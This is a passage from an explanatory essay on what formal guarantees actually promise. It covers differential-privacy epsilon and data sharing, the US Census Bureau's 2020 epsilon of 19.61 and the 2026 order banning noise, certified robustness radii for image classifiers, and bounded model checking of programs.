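ε = ln((11 − 10p)/p)

A 50% chance of a random announcement gives an ε of about 2.5. Participants used a virtual roulette wheel and die to generate practice announcements, and they answered 85% of the comprehension questions correctly at the first attempt. They could see how much the announcement would expose them without knowing the word "epsilon".

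In *Privacy Elasticity* (Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, 2026), average contributions rose from 30.9% of the money when announcements were completely random to 46.9% when they were always true. Participants also responded to the levels in between. The estimated effect was nearly the same, though less precise, in the first round, before anyone knew the noise would change, so participants were not just reacting to the changes between rounds. Each unit increase in epsilon raised contributions by roughly 7%. A 1% change in the price of giving had about three times as much effect as a 1% change in e^ε.

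Participants could not refuse the announcement, so the experiment did not measure willingness to share. But they could change what was announced, and they gave more when others were more likely to find out. Similarly, if an organisation with weak privacy protection requires people to take part, it will have everyone's data, but some people may have behaved differently because they felt watched.

Practice does not always lead people to choose more privacy. In a 2017 experiment by Brooke Bullek and colleagues, which Xiong and colleagues summarise, participants answered sensitive questions with three different amounts of noise, then chose one for a final, highly sensitive question. Three quarters chose the most noise, 5% the middle amount and 20% the least. Those who chose the least mainly said they wanted to answer truthfully. They may have understood that the noise would hide their answers,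 and disliked it because hiding them felt like lying.

### Why the results differ

The difference between hypothetical and real choices can be at most part of the explanation. People may say in surveys that they care about epsilon and then ignore it when the request is real. Smart and colleagues cite earlier research in which perceived risk predicted people's intentions better than what they actually disclosed, so the odds ratio of 0.81 from the workplace survey may overstate how people would respond at a real company. But Dekel and colleagues' participants had real money and some embarrassment at stake, and they still responded to epsilon.

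How much people have to lose probably matters more. The workplace survey described a manager who might retaliate, and over 75% of respondents were concerned or very concerned about this. Far fewer people worried about sharing their browsing histories, at least when academic researchers asked for them. Xiong and colleagues' participants likewise responded to privacy protection mainly when the information was sensitive. Smart and colleagues might have found a larger effect if they had recruited people worried about privacy or had made the request in a company's name.

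The form of the explanation matters too. Telling people that epsilon is 9 gives them a number without its meaning. Telling them that about 98 of 200 answers will change is clearer, but they still have to work out what an observer could learn. The workplace survey gave respondents this information, and the Cornell participants could see the result for themselves. None of these experiments provides good evidence that people respond to a bare value of epsilon.

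Most real deployments don't tell users the odds or give them practice. A company could therefore raise epsilon from 1 to 10 without losing many participants, because those who were reassured by the words "differential privacy" would still see the same words. Some people might refuse to share their data if they knew the odds, but they don't know them, so their objections won't show up as a drop in participation.

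Dekel and colleagues examine a company's incentive to offer privacy, using a hypothetical manufacturer that asks customers to run a test that reports whether their device is defective. A lower epsilon may persuade more customers to take part, but it makes each report less accurate. If the manufacturer cares only about accurate statistics, it will offer privacy only if participation responds very strongly to epsilon. They think the response is probably weak in many real settings because people don't know how well their data are protected. They expect the response to grow as awareness of privacy improves, and suggest regulation where it is unlikely to become strong enough.

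## What happened when the US census stated its epsilon?

US law requires everyone in the country to answer the census, so people can't respond to a weak privacy guarantee by withholding their data. In June 2021, the Census Bureau announced a total epsilon of 19.61 for the population counts that states use to draw electoral districts. It released the counts two months later, so the people who use them knew epsilon in advance and could respond to it. In June 2026, the government banned the Bureau from adding any noise to its statistics.

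### The attack on the 2010 tables

The law requires the Bureau to keep each person's answers confidential. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges some details between randomly chosen records. Swapping has no epsilon, and the Bureau did not tell users how many records it had swapped.

A census publishes so many tables that someone can use them to reconstruct individual records. If a block has three residents, and separate tables give their sexes, age groups and races, only a few combinations of three people may fit all the tables. The Census Bureau tried this on its own 2010 results. It reported in 2019 that the reconstructed records matched the real ones on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for 46% of the population, and that it had correctly named 17% using commercial databases. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who study historical population data, later argued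 that chance alone would produce many of the matches between reconstructed and real records.

The Bureau then tested several replacements for swapping. According to Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, it chose differential privacy because that kept the statistics most useful among the options that stopped the attack. It set the parameters to get as much accuracy as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not to make the proved bound reassuring in itself.

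### From 6 to 19.61

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior Bureau officials, set the budget. To show users what to expect, the Bureau ran the 2010 answers through the new system several times and published the results, which anyone could compare with the original 2010 tables.

| Release | Total ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| First test, October 2019 | 6 | 403 |
| Tests in 2020 | 4.5 | 90 |
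| Main test, April 2021 | 12.2 | about 199,000 |
| Final settings, June 2021 | 19.61 | about 328 million |

The large increases in epsilon in 2021 followed demands for accuracy. For the April test, the Bureau aimed to get the share of the largest racial or ethnic group right to within five percentage points, at least 95% of the time, in any area with 500 or more people. Users wanted more accuracy, and the committee raised epsilon again. The comments came mainly from people who work with the tables and had reason to want less noise, while respondents had no comparable way to ask for stronger privacy.

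The rows are not strictly comparable, because the Bureau changed the type of noise. The early tests had a δ of zero. The later guarantees used the same variant of differential privacy as Google's keyboard models, with the parameter ρ, and the Bureau converted them into an epsilon with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so some of the rise in epsilon comes from the conversion.

### What data users objected to

Most complaints concerned the figures. The Bureau's software turned the noisy counts into whole numbers that were never negative and that added up correctly, which introduced a bias. If an empty block receives noise of −3, the software reports zero, but if it receives +3, it may report three people. Small counts therefore tend to rise, and because the totals are fixed, larger counts elsewhere have to fall. Some blocks ended up with children and no adults. Christopher Kenny and colleagues analysed the April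 2021 test data and found that racially or politically mixed precincts tended to lose people, which could distort the drawing of districts. Alabama sued to stop the method, and a three-judge court rejected its request in June 2021.

danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy studied the dispute in *Differential Perspectives* (2022) and concluded that the parties held different pictures of what census data are. Many users treated a block count as a fact. To the computer scientists it was already an estimate, affected by people who never replied, records that the Bureau filled in and, since 1990, swapping. By publishing exact-looking whole numbers for decades, the Bureau had encouraged the first picture. Differential privacy made the uncertainty public, and trust in the data and in the Bureau suffered. boyd and Sarathy doubted that technical repairs or clearer explanations would be enough. They thought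 the parties would have to rebuild a shared idea, which they call a "statistical imaginary", of what the numbers represent.

The second picture is reasonable given the size of other census errors. The opinion in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026), from a federal court in Florida, cites the Bureau's own follow-up survey, which suggested that the 2020 census had missed about 3.48% of Florida's population, or roughly three quarters of a million people. The Bureau added no noise to state totals, so differential privacy did not contribute to this error. The opinion also mentions 10.9 million people nationwide whose entire records the Bureau had imputed, or filled in statistically.

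But a planner who accepts that a count is uncertain can still object to an agency adding avoidable error, especially for a small town where a few people make a difference. boyd and Sarathy explain the bitterness of the argument better than they explain how much noise would have been right.

### Over 300 million

Read literally, ε = 19.61 allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about 328 million. The country had 331 million residents in 2020. Ignoring δ, an attacker who initially thought each resident equally likely to be the person behind a record could end up about 50% sure of the right one.

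Some specialists accepted this reading too. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, calculated in a 2022 report for the Bureau that the published epsilon and delta permit an attacker who accepts 1% false positives to detect nearly everyone. The epsilon of 19.61 covers only the redistricting data. Later tables based on the same answers add to the total epsilon, which is presumably why Tech Policy Press put the census figure at around 40.

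### What the release guarantees

In November 2026, Masayuki Terada and three colleagues in Japan went back to the original guarantee in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026). They first reproduced the Bureau's total epsilon of 19.61. The Bureau had converted the guarantees for people's records and housing units separately, rounded the two epsilons to 17.14 and 2.47, and added them.

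The order of operations matters. Adding the two values of ρ first gives 2.63, and converting that sum once gives an epsilon of about 17.4. This makes the factor e^ε nearly nine times smaller, though the noise in the tables is unchanged. Choosing δ = 10⁻⁵, as machine learning engineers often do, would lower epsilon to about 12.7, but that δ is far above 1/n for a population of 331 million, so the Bureau was right to accept the larger epsilon.

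Terada and colleagues avoid δ. They fix the attacker's false positive rate, use ρ to calculate the highest possible true positive rate, and find the ordinary epsilon, with δ at zero, that gives the same limit. They call this the operationally equivalent epsilon. At a 1% false positive rate, the census guarantee limits the true positive rate to about 70%. Ordinary differential privacy limits it to e^ε times 1%, so e^ε must be about 70, and ε is 4.25.

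| False positive rate | Highest detection rate, from ε = 19.61 and δ | From the original guarantee | Operationally equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.99% | 70% | 4.25 |
| 5% | over 99.99% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 10% | over 99.99% | 96% | 3.18 |

So the redistricting data have a real guarantee, though not a strong one, that is not apparent from the published pair. The equivalent epsilon of 2.94 is lower than 4.25, but it corresponds to a detection limit of 95%, well above the 40% to 70% that Dibia and colleagues' experts considered meaningful protection. The equivalent epsilon also depends on the chosen false positive rate. The same method gives an epsilon of about 7 at a rate of 0.01%, which may be more relevant for someone searching through millions of people. Terada and colleagues object that an organisation can choose δ to make its epsilon look small. It could choose a false positive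 rate for the same purpose, unless it publishes the whole curve or a range, which they also provide for.

Tighter analyses suggest that the release protects people somewhat better than this. The 70% is the most that ρ alone allows for any mechanism. The Bureau used a whole-number version of Gaussian noise. If it behaves like ordinary Gaussian noise, which would need separate proof, the three detection limits fall to 49%, 74% and 84%. Buxin Su, Weijie Su and Chendi Wang (2024) applied this more exact analysis to the noise across the census's eight geographical levels and found that the Bureau could have reduced its variance by 15% to 25% with almost the same privacy. Loose accounting therefore made the data less accurate than necessary, and data users could fairly have complained if they had known.

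All these limits also assume an attacker who knows everybody else's answers. An attacker who already knows a person's county and wants to find their census block learns nothing about the block from the state and county tables, so only part of the privacy budget applies to that attack.

### The order of June 2026

The Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) took effect on 4 June. It bans "noise infusion" in every statistical product of the Census Bureau and of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes the national accounts. The preferred method is coarsening, which means publishing less detail through rounding, grouping or ranges. Suppression, the withholding of figures, is allowed as a last resort. The main reason stated in the order is that the department's primary objective is to give the public accurate and objective information. The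 order leaves the confidentiality laws in force and mentions neither epsilon nor differential privacy.

In August, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) gave a fuller explanation, saying that the policy responded to concerns that noise had made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau also counts swapping and synthetic data as noise, although its own quality standards, in a Bureau copy archived in 2012, had listed them as separate techniques. Under the Bureau's current reading, the order forbids the main method of the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses as well as that of 2020.

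Critics doubt that the ban will produce better figures. Desfontaines expects future releases to be either useless compared with past ones or very unsafe, because the Bureau must still prevent reconstruction but has fewer tools to do so. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) argues that noise is often more accurate than rounding. Suppose 100 blocks have four residents each and an agency rounds every count to the nearest ten. The blocks then add up to zero instead of 400. With random noise of about five people per block, the errors largely cancel, and the sum will typically be within about 50 of the truth. The agency can publish the total of 400 separately, but it can't do this for every group of blocks that someone may want.

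Accounts also differ on who made the decision. The Bureau says the department developed the policy with the Bureau's technical guidance. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) describes an order that overrode the agencies' expertise and took effect without public comment.

### What the officials conceded

On 2 August, the Bureau's leaders answered questions for more than an hour at a statistics conference in Boston. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that they assured the audience no product would end because of the order. They accepted that there would be less detail for small areas and small groups. "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable," said Michael Hawes, who chaired the session.

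Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* gives a more pessimistic account of the same session. Citing attendees' notes, it reports that officials confirmed entire data sets would no longer be published. Both accounts could be true if "product" means a whole series and "data set" means some of the tables in it, but neither makes this clear. Rural areas have the most to lose. APDU points out that 33 Kansas counties each have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, so even county figures may be hard to publish.

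The first visible effect was a delay to the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey of incomes, housing and other subjects. On 4 August, the Bureau announced that it could not yet give a release date for the new one-year results. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of over 800 organisations, blamed the order in a letter to the commerce secretary. The Bureau published the results on 29 October, according to its *Updates* (2026).

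The ban has delays and exceptions. The survey has until 2029 to comply fully. One set of employment statistics will keep its noise for now, because about a dozen states require it in their data-supply agreements. Bureau staff can still use noise in conference papers that carry a disclaimer. Hart adds that the Bureau may round figures up or down at random, which is noise by most definitions, if the committee that once set epsilon approves it for a given product. The 2030 census can't use this exception. The Bureau plans to publish test data for that census in mid-2027, so as of December 2026 nobody outside the Bureau can say how much detail the new methods will preserve.

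### How much of this was about epsilon?

A number nobody could interpret seems to have helped undermine the guarantee. Critics used the epsilon of 19.61 to make a second argument, that the Bureau had damaged the data without protecting anyone. A figure such as "at most 70% detection at 1% false positives" would have been easier to defend, though the 95% in the next row would not have been.

If the Bureau had reported an epsilon of 4.25 in 2021 and changed nothing else, the noise and the odd blocks would have been the same, and the redistricting researchers would have had the same complaints. The objections also began with the test releases of 2019, when epsilon was 6, and the Bureau raised it in response. People who think an epsilon is too weak ask for more noise. The order instead demands that no noise be added, whatever the epsilon, and it also covers swapping, which never had an epsilon.

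Accuracy explains much more of the ban, since it was data users' main complaint and is the order's stated purpose, but it can't fully explain it. According to APDU, even critics of the 2020 method are deeply concerned about the order. If accuracy had been the only aim, the department could have kept noise wherever it gave better results than rounding, or told the Bureau to use the slack that Su and colleagues found.

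The law requires confidentiality but sets no epsilon, and the 2026 order did not change the confidentiality duty. The Florida suit has not produced a ruling on whether noise is lawful. It began in September 2025 as a challenge to both differential privacy and imputation, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. The court dismissed it in February 2026 because it came too late. A new complaint relied on imputation, and the court dismissed it in July for lateness and lack of standing. The plaintiffs appealed, and in October the federal government, which had banned noise four months earlier, asked the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal. The Supreme Court's *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) docket showed no decision by late November.

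The remaining explanation is politics, for which the evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. News From The States reports that the White House adviser Stephen Miller co-founded America First Legal, which brought the Florida suit. Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) quotes a critic who wrote in April that differential privacy had "defrauded" Americans and replaced real communities with "statistical fiction". APDU says the order is already being used to justify removing some demographic information from the census. Desfontaines calls it an open secret that political operatives once reconstructed individual records from census tables to help them draw favourable districts, which the noise prevented. The Bureau's leaders deny any political aim, and their denial would be easier to accept if the department had consulted the public first. But many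 of the complaints about accuracy came from scholars with no evident party interest, and anyone could use those complaints.

Hart argued from the floor in Boston that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of epsilon as technical, when it was a policy decision about acceptable risk. This criticism is only partly fair, because a policy committee had made that decision in public and after consultation. But people could hardly debate a level of risk that the Bureau expressed as 19.61. If they had understood it, some might have defended the method when the department moved against it, and others might have asked for stronger protection.

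The 2030 census won't have the same problem, because coarsening and suppression have no parameter like epsilon. Officials in Boston argued that users can at least see which figures are rounded or missing. The Bureau has not yet explained how it will measure the remaining risk to the people counted in the tables.

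## What does a certified radius tell a deployer?

An attacker can often make an image classifier give a different answer by changing a photograph so slightly that nobody sees the difference. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and adding random noise can make a classifier harder to fool with them. A certified radius guarantees that there are none within a certain distance of an image, but a deployer still has to judge whether that distance covers anything an attacker might actually do.

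### From noisy copies to a radius

Randomized smoothing is a way to compute certified radii that works with almost any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the formula that much later work relies on in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

Take a photograph of a stop sign whose colour values run from 0 to 1. The system makes many copies and adds different random noise to each, drawing the change to every colour value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). The original classifier labels all the copies, and the system returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The system's answer then stays the same for every image closer to the photograph, in straight-line distance, than

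R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the certified radius R is about 1.16.

The formula works because a slightly altered photograph produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies as the original. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that this overlap limits how much a label's probability can change, whatever the classifier. In the example, an attacker who moves the photograph by 0.5 can lower the probability of "stop sign" from 99% to 91% at worst. At a distance of 1.16, it can fall to 50%, and another label may become the most likely. Gaussian differential privacy uses the same comparison of two bell curves, with μ equal to the distance divided by σ. The first guarantees for smoothing were derived from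 differential privacy.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate pA, then sets pB to 1 − pA, which is a conservative choice. If about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "stop sign", pA is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the stated radius is too large. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 of them at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

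The radius therefore depends partly on how much computation is used to estimate it. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels every copy "stop sign". With 100 copies, the procedure certifies a radius of 0.75, and with 100,000 it certifies 1.9. A buyer who saw only these two radii would probably think they described two classifiers, one much more robust than the other.

A working system can't spend two minutes on each image, so it makes its predictions from far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer for 12% of ImageNet photographs because no label was far enough ahead. An attacker can cause this failure without leaving the certified radius. Changing the stop sign image by 1.1 may reduce the probability of the right label to 55%, and a system that uses 100 copies will then often give no answer. The theorem still holds, since "stop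 sign" remains the most probable label, but the car gets no label to use in deciding whether to brake.

Bound propagation avoids sampling. It starts with the range each colour value may take and calculates, layer by layer, the resulting range for every number inside the network. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is still above the highest possible score for any other label, no permitted change can alter the answer. The result doesn't depend on chance, but the calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the method may fail to certify an image that is safe. It also needs too much memory and time for many large networks.

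### What fits inside a radius

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, which ordinary image files store as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A radius of 0.5 covers changing one value by half its range, or all of them by about a third of a step. Files can't store a third of a step, but an attacker could reach the same distance by changing about 16,000 values by one step each. Cohen and colleagues give similar examples for a radius of 1, which covers changing one value by 255 steps, 100 values by 25, or 1,000 values by 8.

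The stop sign's radius of 1.16 is smaller than it sounds, and distance in this sense is only loosely related to what people see. Making the whole photograph one step brighter moves it by 1.52, which is outside the radius, although no human would notice the change. A sticker that covers 20 × 20 pixels and changes their colours by half the range moves it by about 17. The radius does cover changing one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, which might show up as a coloured dot.

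The same radius also allows a larger change to every colour value in a smaller image. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with only 3,072 colour values each, a radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by 2.3 steps, about seven times as much as in the larger photograph. Cohen and colleagues respond that a higher-resolution image can tolerate more noise before its content disappears, so engineers can use a larger σ and get a larger radius. This is a good reason to expect larger radii for larger images, but it means that a deployer can't compare radii without knowing the resolution.

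Researchers measure distance in several ways. The straight-line distance used so far is called L2. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the L1 distance is the sum of all the changes. They are easy to confuse because a radius given only as "0.15" could be any of the three. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests a detector of network attacks against L∞ changes of 0.05 and 0.15, and lists the results beside certificates for L2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15. The paper warns, as a vendor's brochure might not, that the two columns cover different sets of changes and that the comparison is only a consistency check.

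*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that the network BRONet-L gives correct and certified answers for 57.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.28. When an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, the same network gets only 21.0% right. The proof still holds, because it covers only changes with an L2 length of up to 0.28, and changing every value by 8 steps has an L2 length of 1.74.

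### Where the benchmark radii come from

Cohen and colleagues report results at radii of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. They explain what changes of these sizes could do to pixels but offer no test with human viewers to support choosing these round numbers. Jin and colleagues say that computer vision researchers commonly assume people won't notice small changes. Any link between the benchmark radii and human perception depends mostly on this assumption. Later papers often reuse earlier radii, presumably so that readers can compare results.

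The noise level σ also limits the certified radius, which can't exceed about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. Raising σ allows larger radii, but the classifier then has to recognise objects through heavier noise. *Beyond Classification* (2025) measured this effect for a version of smoothing that first removes some of the noise with an image-generating model. Light noise barely changed the scores, but heavy noise cut a classification score from 94.9 to 80.6 and the score for outlining objects in a picture from 79.3 to 61.3. An engineer who picks σ to keep accuracy acceptable, like one who picks epsilon that way, has not yet considered what an attacker could do.

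The usual measure of progress is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. The next table gives figures from 2019, 2025 and 2026. SABR is a method of training networks for bound propagation. The last row comes from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). The third and fourth columns give each radius in steps out of 255.

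| System and images | Radius | Largest change to one value alone | Largest equal change to all values | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | 127 | 0.33 | 67% | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet | L2, 2 | 255 | 1.3 | 57% | 19% |
| BRONet-L, CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 | 36 | 0.65 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| BRONet-L, CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.42 | 108 | 1.9 | 81.6% | 42.5% |
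| SABR, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.008 | 2 | 2 | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| SABR, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 8 | 8 | 52.0% | 35.3% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing, CIFAR-10 | L1, 0.5 | 127 | 0.04 | – | 86.1% |

The SABR network, with 35.3% certified accuracy, is the only system in the table that covers a change of 8 steps to every value. Someone who read only the radius and the certified accuracy would instead pick the last row, with 86.1% at 0.5, because both numbers are larger. But that is an L1 radius, which covers strictly less than an L2 radius of 0.5 on the same images. If every value changes equally, it allows a change of only a twenty-fifth of a step to each.

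The ImageNet rows are the oldest, and researchers have improved on them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained classifiers to cope with the errors that a noise-removing model makes, and set new records for L2 certificates on ImageNet and two smaller datasets. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks whose scores provably can't change faster than the image does. The gap between the two highest scores in such a network gives a radius with no sampling and no chance of error. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters. The LipNeXt networks have one to two billion, and certified up to 8 percentage points more of ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1.

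Certified accuracy can also bound the real risk more tightly than most epsilons do. *LiST* (2026) explains that it is a lower limit on a system's true accuracy under attack, while the accuracy measured under actual attacks is an upper limit, because a better attack may exist. For one CIFAR-10 network trained for bound propagation, the two limits were 35.3% and 35.4% for changes of up to 8 steps. This precision required a large loss of ordinary accuracy, as the network recognised only 48.9% of the unaltered images.

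### Stable answers and correct answers

Andrew Cullen and three colleagues argued in *Position* (2025) that today's certificates may offer more security theater than security. They work in the field themselves, and one of them, Benjamin Rubinstein, also worked on the rounding attacks by Jin and colleagues. They mainly object that researchers describe the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, when it is only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest image that the model classifies differently.

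The two descriptions agree if the original answer is right, but in use nobody knows whether it is. Suppose an attacker has altered the photograph of the stop sign until the system reads it as a speed limit sign. The system receives only the altered photograph and may certify it too. The radius then protects the wrong answer and may even measure the distance back to the right one. Cullen and colleagues also imagine a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same label with a probability of 75% every time. With two labels and σ = 0.5, the formula still gives every image a radius of 0.34.

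*Position* concludes that a certificate carries no information about whether someone has tampered with an image. That is true, but the certificate still tells a deployer what tampering could have done. If the system certifies a received photograph to a radius of 1.16, it gives the same label to every photograph within that distance, including the untampered original if it is that close. So any tampering either left the label unchanged or moved the image by at least 1.16. *Position* accepts this guarantee for attackers who stay within the radius. Its value depends on how far real attackers move an image, and brightening a photograph by one step already moves it further than 1.16.

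*Position* remarks that a radius of 2 probably doesn't convey enough to judge the risk. Depending on the dataset, all the other examples might lie within that distance, or none. Two photographs of the same scene are about 3 apart if each of their 150,528 colour values differs by two steps, so a radius of 2 is small for such images. But if loan applications have ten entries, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the two most different applications possible are only 3.2 apart, and a radius of 2 would probably take in most other applicants. The system would then be giving nearly everyone the same answer, which would be a bad sign. A larger radius is therefore no longer safer once it exceeds the differences that ought to change the answer.

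A certified radius is harder to disclose than epsilon. An attacker who can see the certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be and can search elsewhere, so Cullen and colleagues want to limit access to trusted people. That may be wise, but outside users would then see the word "certified" without a number. A deployer also can't make the radius safe by subtracting a small margin. Jin and colleagues found rounding errors ranging from 10⁻¹³ to 1,000 and could still attack some systems after subtracting 0.1. They recommend arithmetic that tracks rounding errors.

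*Position* considers two objections. The first is that a certificate improves security even if it doesn't make a model completely secure. Cullen and colleagues reply that certificates may create a false sense of security. The second is that certificates are for technical users for now, so clearer explanations can wait. They reply that technical users also need to know the limits, and that managers and other non-specialists will rely on the claims without seeing the caveats. Both replies are plausible, but they are predictions. The closest evidence in the paper comes from differential privacy, where researchers have studied how explanations affect people's willingness to share data. Cullen and colleagues call for similar work on certificates.

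Other certification researchers partly address this problem by measuring certified accuracy, which counts only correct labels, so the useless classifier above would score badly on any varied set of test images. A deployer can use this figure to choose between two models if the test images resemble the ones the system will receive and the radius suits the threat. It doesn't help with a newly arrived image, because nobody has the correct label for it.

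The label "certified" now covers several kinds of promise. Hu and colleagues' radii are certain, apart from rounding, while each of Cohen and colleagues' radii has a 0.1% chance of being too large. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of smoothing and then calibrates its predictions on known examples, which normally relies on new images resembling the old ones. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* offers certificates that take less computing but have "marginal" guarantees, which usually means they hold on average over many inputs and not for each one. These are reasonable ways to avoid 1,500 hours of computing, but a buyer would need to ask which kind of certificate a vendor means.

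### Who would be reading the radius

The people who might use certified radii have mostly worried about other things. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed machine learning developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Ten named poisoning (tampering with the training data) as the attack that would hurt them most, and only two named adversarial examples. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning software already resisted such attacks.

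Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, mostly recruited through a freelancing website. Nearly half had not known about attacks on machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. None knew of any ready-made tool, though several said they would look for one in the software they already used. One ran models that outsiders could query but believed that adversarial examples required access to the company's internal systems, and so would see no reason to ask for a certified radius.

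This lack of interest is not always a mistake. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), and only three described an incident in which an altered or tailored input had misled a model. Two of these incidents involved self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the error on purpose. Practitioners who considered such attacks irrelevant mostly said that outsiders couldn't reach the data or that the attack made no sense for their product. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) and found that researchers often assume more access than real attackers would have, including far more queries to the model. They also mention earlier criticism that the academic way of measuring an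 attacker's changes is impractical, and this criticism applies to certified radii too.

Awareness may have risen since then, but the newest survey, of 12 professionals, is too small to tell. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that concern about these attacks was associated with a background in security but not in machine learning. The p-values for work experience were 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, which is hardly a difference in a sample of that size.

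Practitioners do have firm views on how much accuracy they would give up for a defence. Some whom Mink and colleagues interviewed thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the threat was serious. Others, especially where errors cost a bank money, would not accept any loss of accuracy. It would be hard to persuade them to accept a drop from 94.9 to 80.6, as in the test with heavy noise, and they would want to know exactly what they were getting in return.

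None of these surveys examines how people interpret a radius, and there appears to be no published experiment on it, although there are experiments on epsilon and data sharing. A simple experiment would show buyers the same classifier, described as certified, with a radius of 0.05 for some and 0.5 for others, and ask whether they would deploy it and which other precautions they would keep. Researchers could then also give the radius in brightness steps to see whether the answers changed.

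An engineer quoted by Siva Kumar and colleagues didn't expect any system to be immune to deception but wanted to know its confidence levels, expected performance and possible failure modes, and asked, "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?" Certified accuracy gives partial information about performance. A radius can't show how bad the worst outcome would be, because it is the same whether the classifier mistakes a stop sign for another stop sign of a different shape or for a sign that lets the car drive on.

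## What does "verified" mean when the proof stops at a bound?

Bounds on proofs about ordinary programs are easier to interpret than a pixel distance, since they are usually given in megabytes or loop iterations. It is harder to notice that a proof has a bound, or to tell what it leaves unproven beyond that bound.

### Unrolling a loop

Take a program that copies a text into a buffer, a strip of memory with eight places numbered 0 to 7:

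```
i = 0
while text[i] is not the end mark:
    buffer[i] = text[i]
    i = i + 1
```

Any text longer than eight characters overruns the buffer, an error that attackers have exploited for decades. Bounded model checking looks for such errors by replacing the loop with k copies of its body, each of which runs only if the loop would still be going. The new program has no loops, so a tool can translate it into one logical formula that is true only if some check fails. A solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds any, the developer has an input that triggers the error. If none exist, no input can cause the error within k rounds.

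With k = 5, the solver finds no error, because five copies write only to places 0 to 4. This is a proof for texts of up to five characters, but it doesn't cover longer ones. A developer who saw only "verification successful" could easily ship the faulty program.

An unwinding assertion closes this gap by checking, after the last copy, that the loop has finished. A six-character text now fails the check, and the tool reports that k was too small. With k = 9, the solver finds the overrun. If the developer then limits the loop to eight characters, every check passes with k = 8, and the proof holds for texts of any length because no text can keep the loop running longer. Nobody has to judge whether k is large enough because the tool checks it, but there is no equivalent check for epsilon.

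### How engineers choose the bound

Amazon uses this technique on C programs with a tool called CBMC and on Rust programs with Kani, which is built on CBMC. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice of a bound with a greatest-common-divisor function from Firecracker, the software that keeps customers' programs apart on Amazon's servers. For 64-bit numbers the function's loop runs at most 93 times, so k = 94 is enough for a complete proof. But the formula becomes so large that the solver had not finished after an hour.

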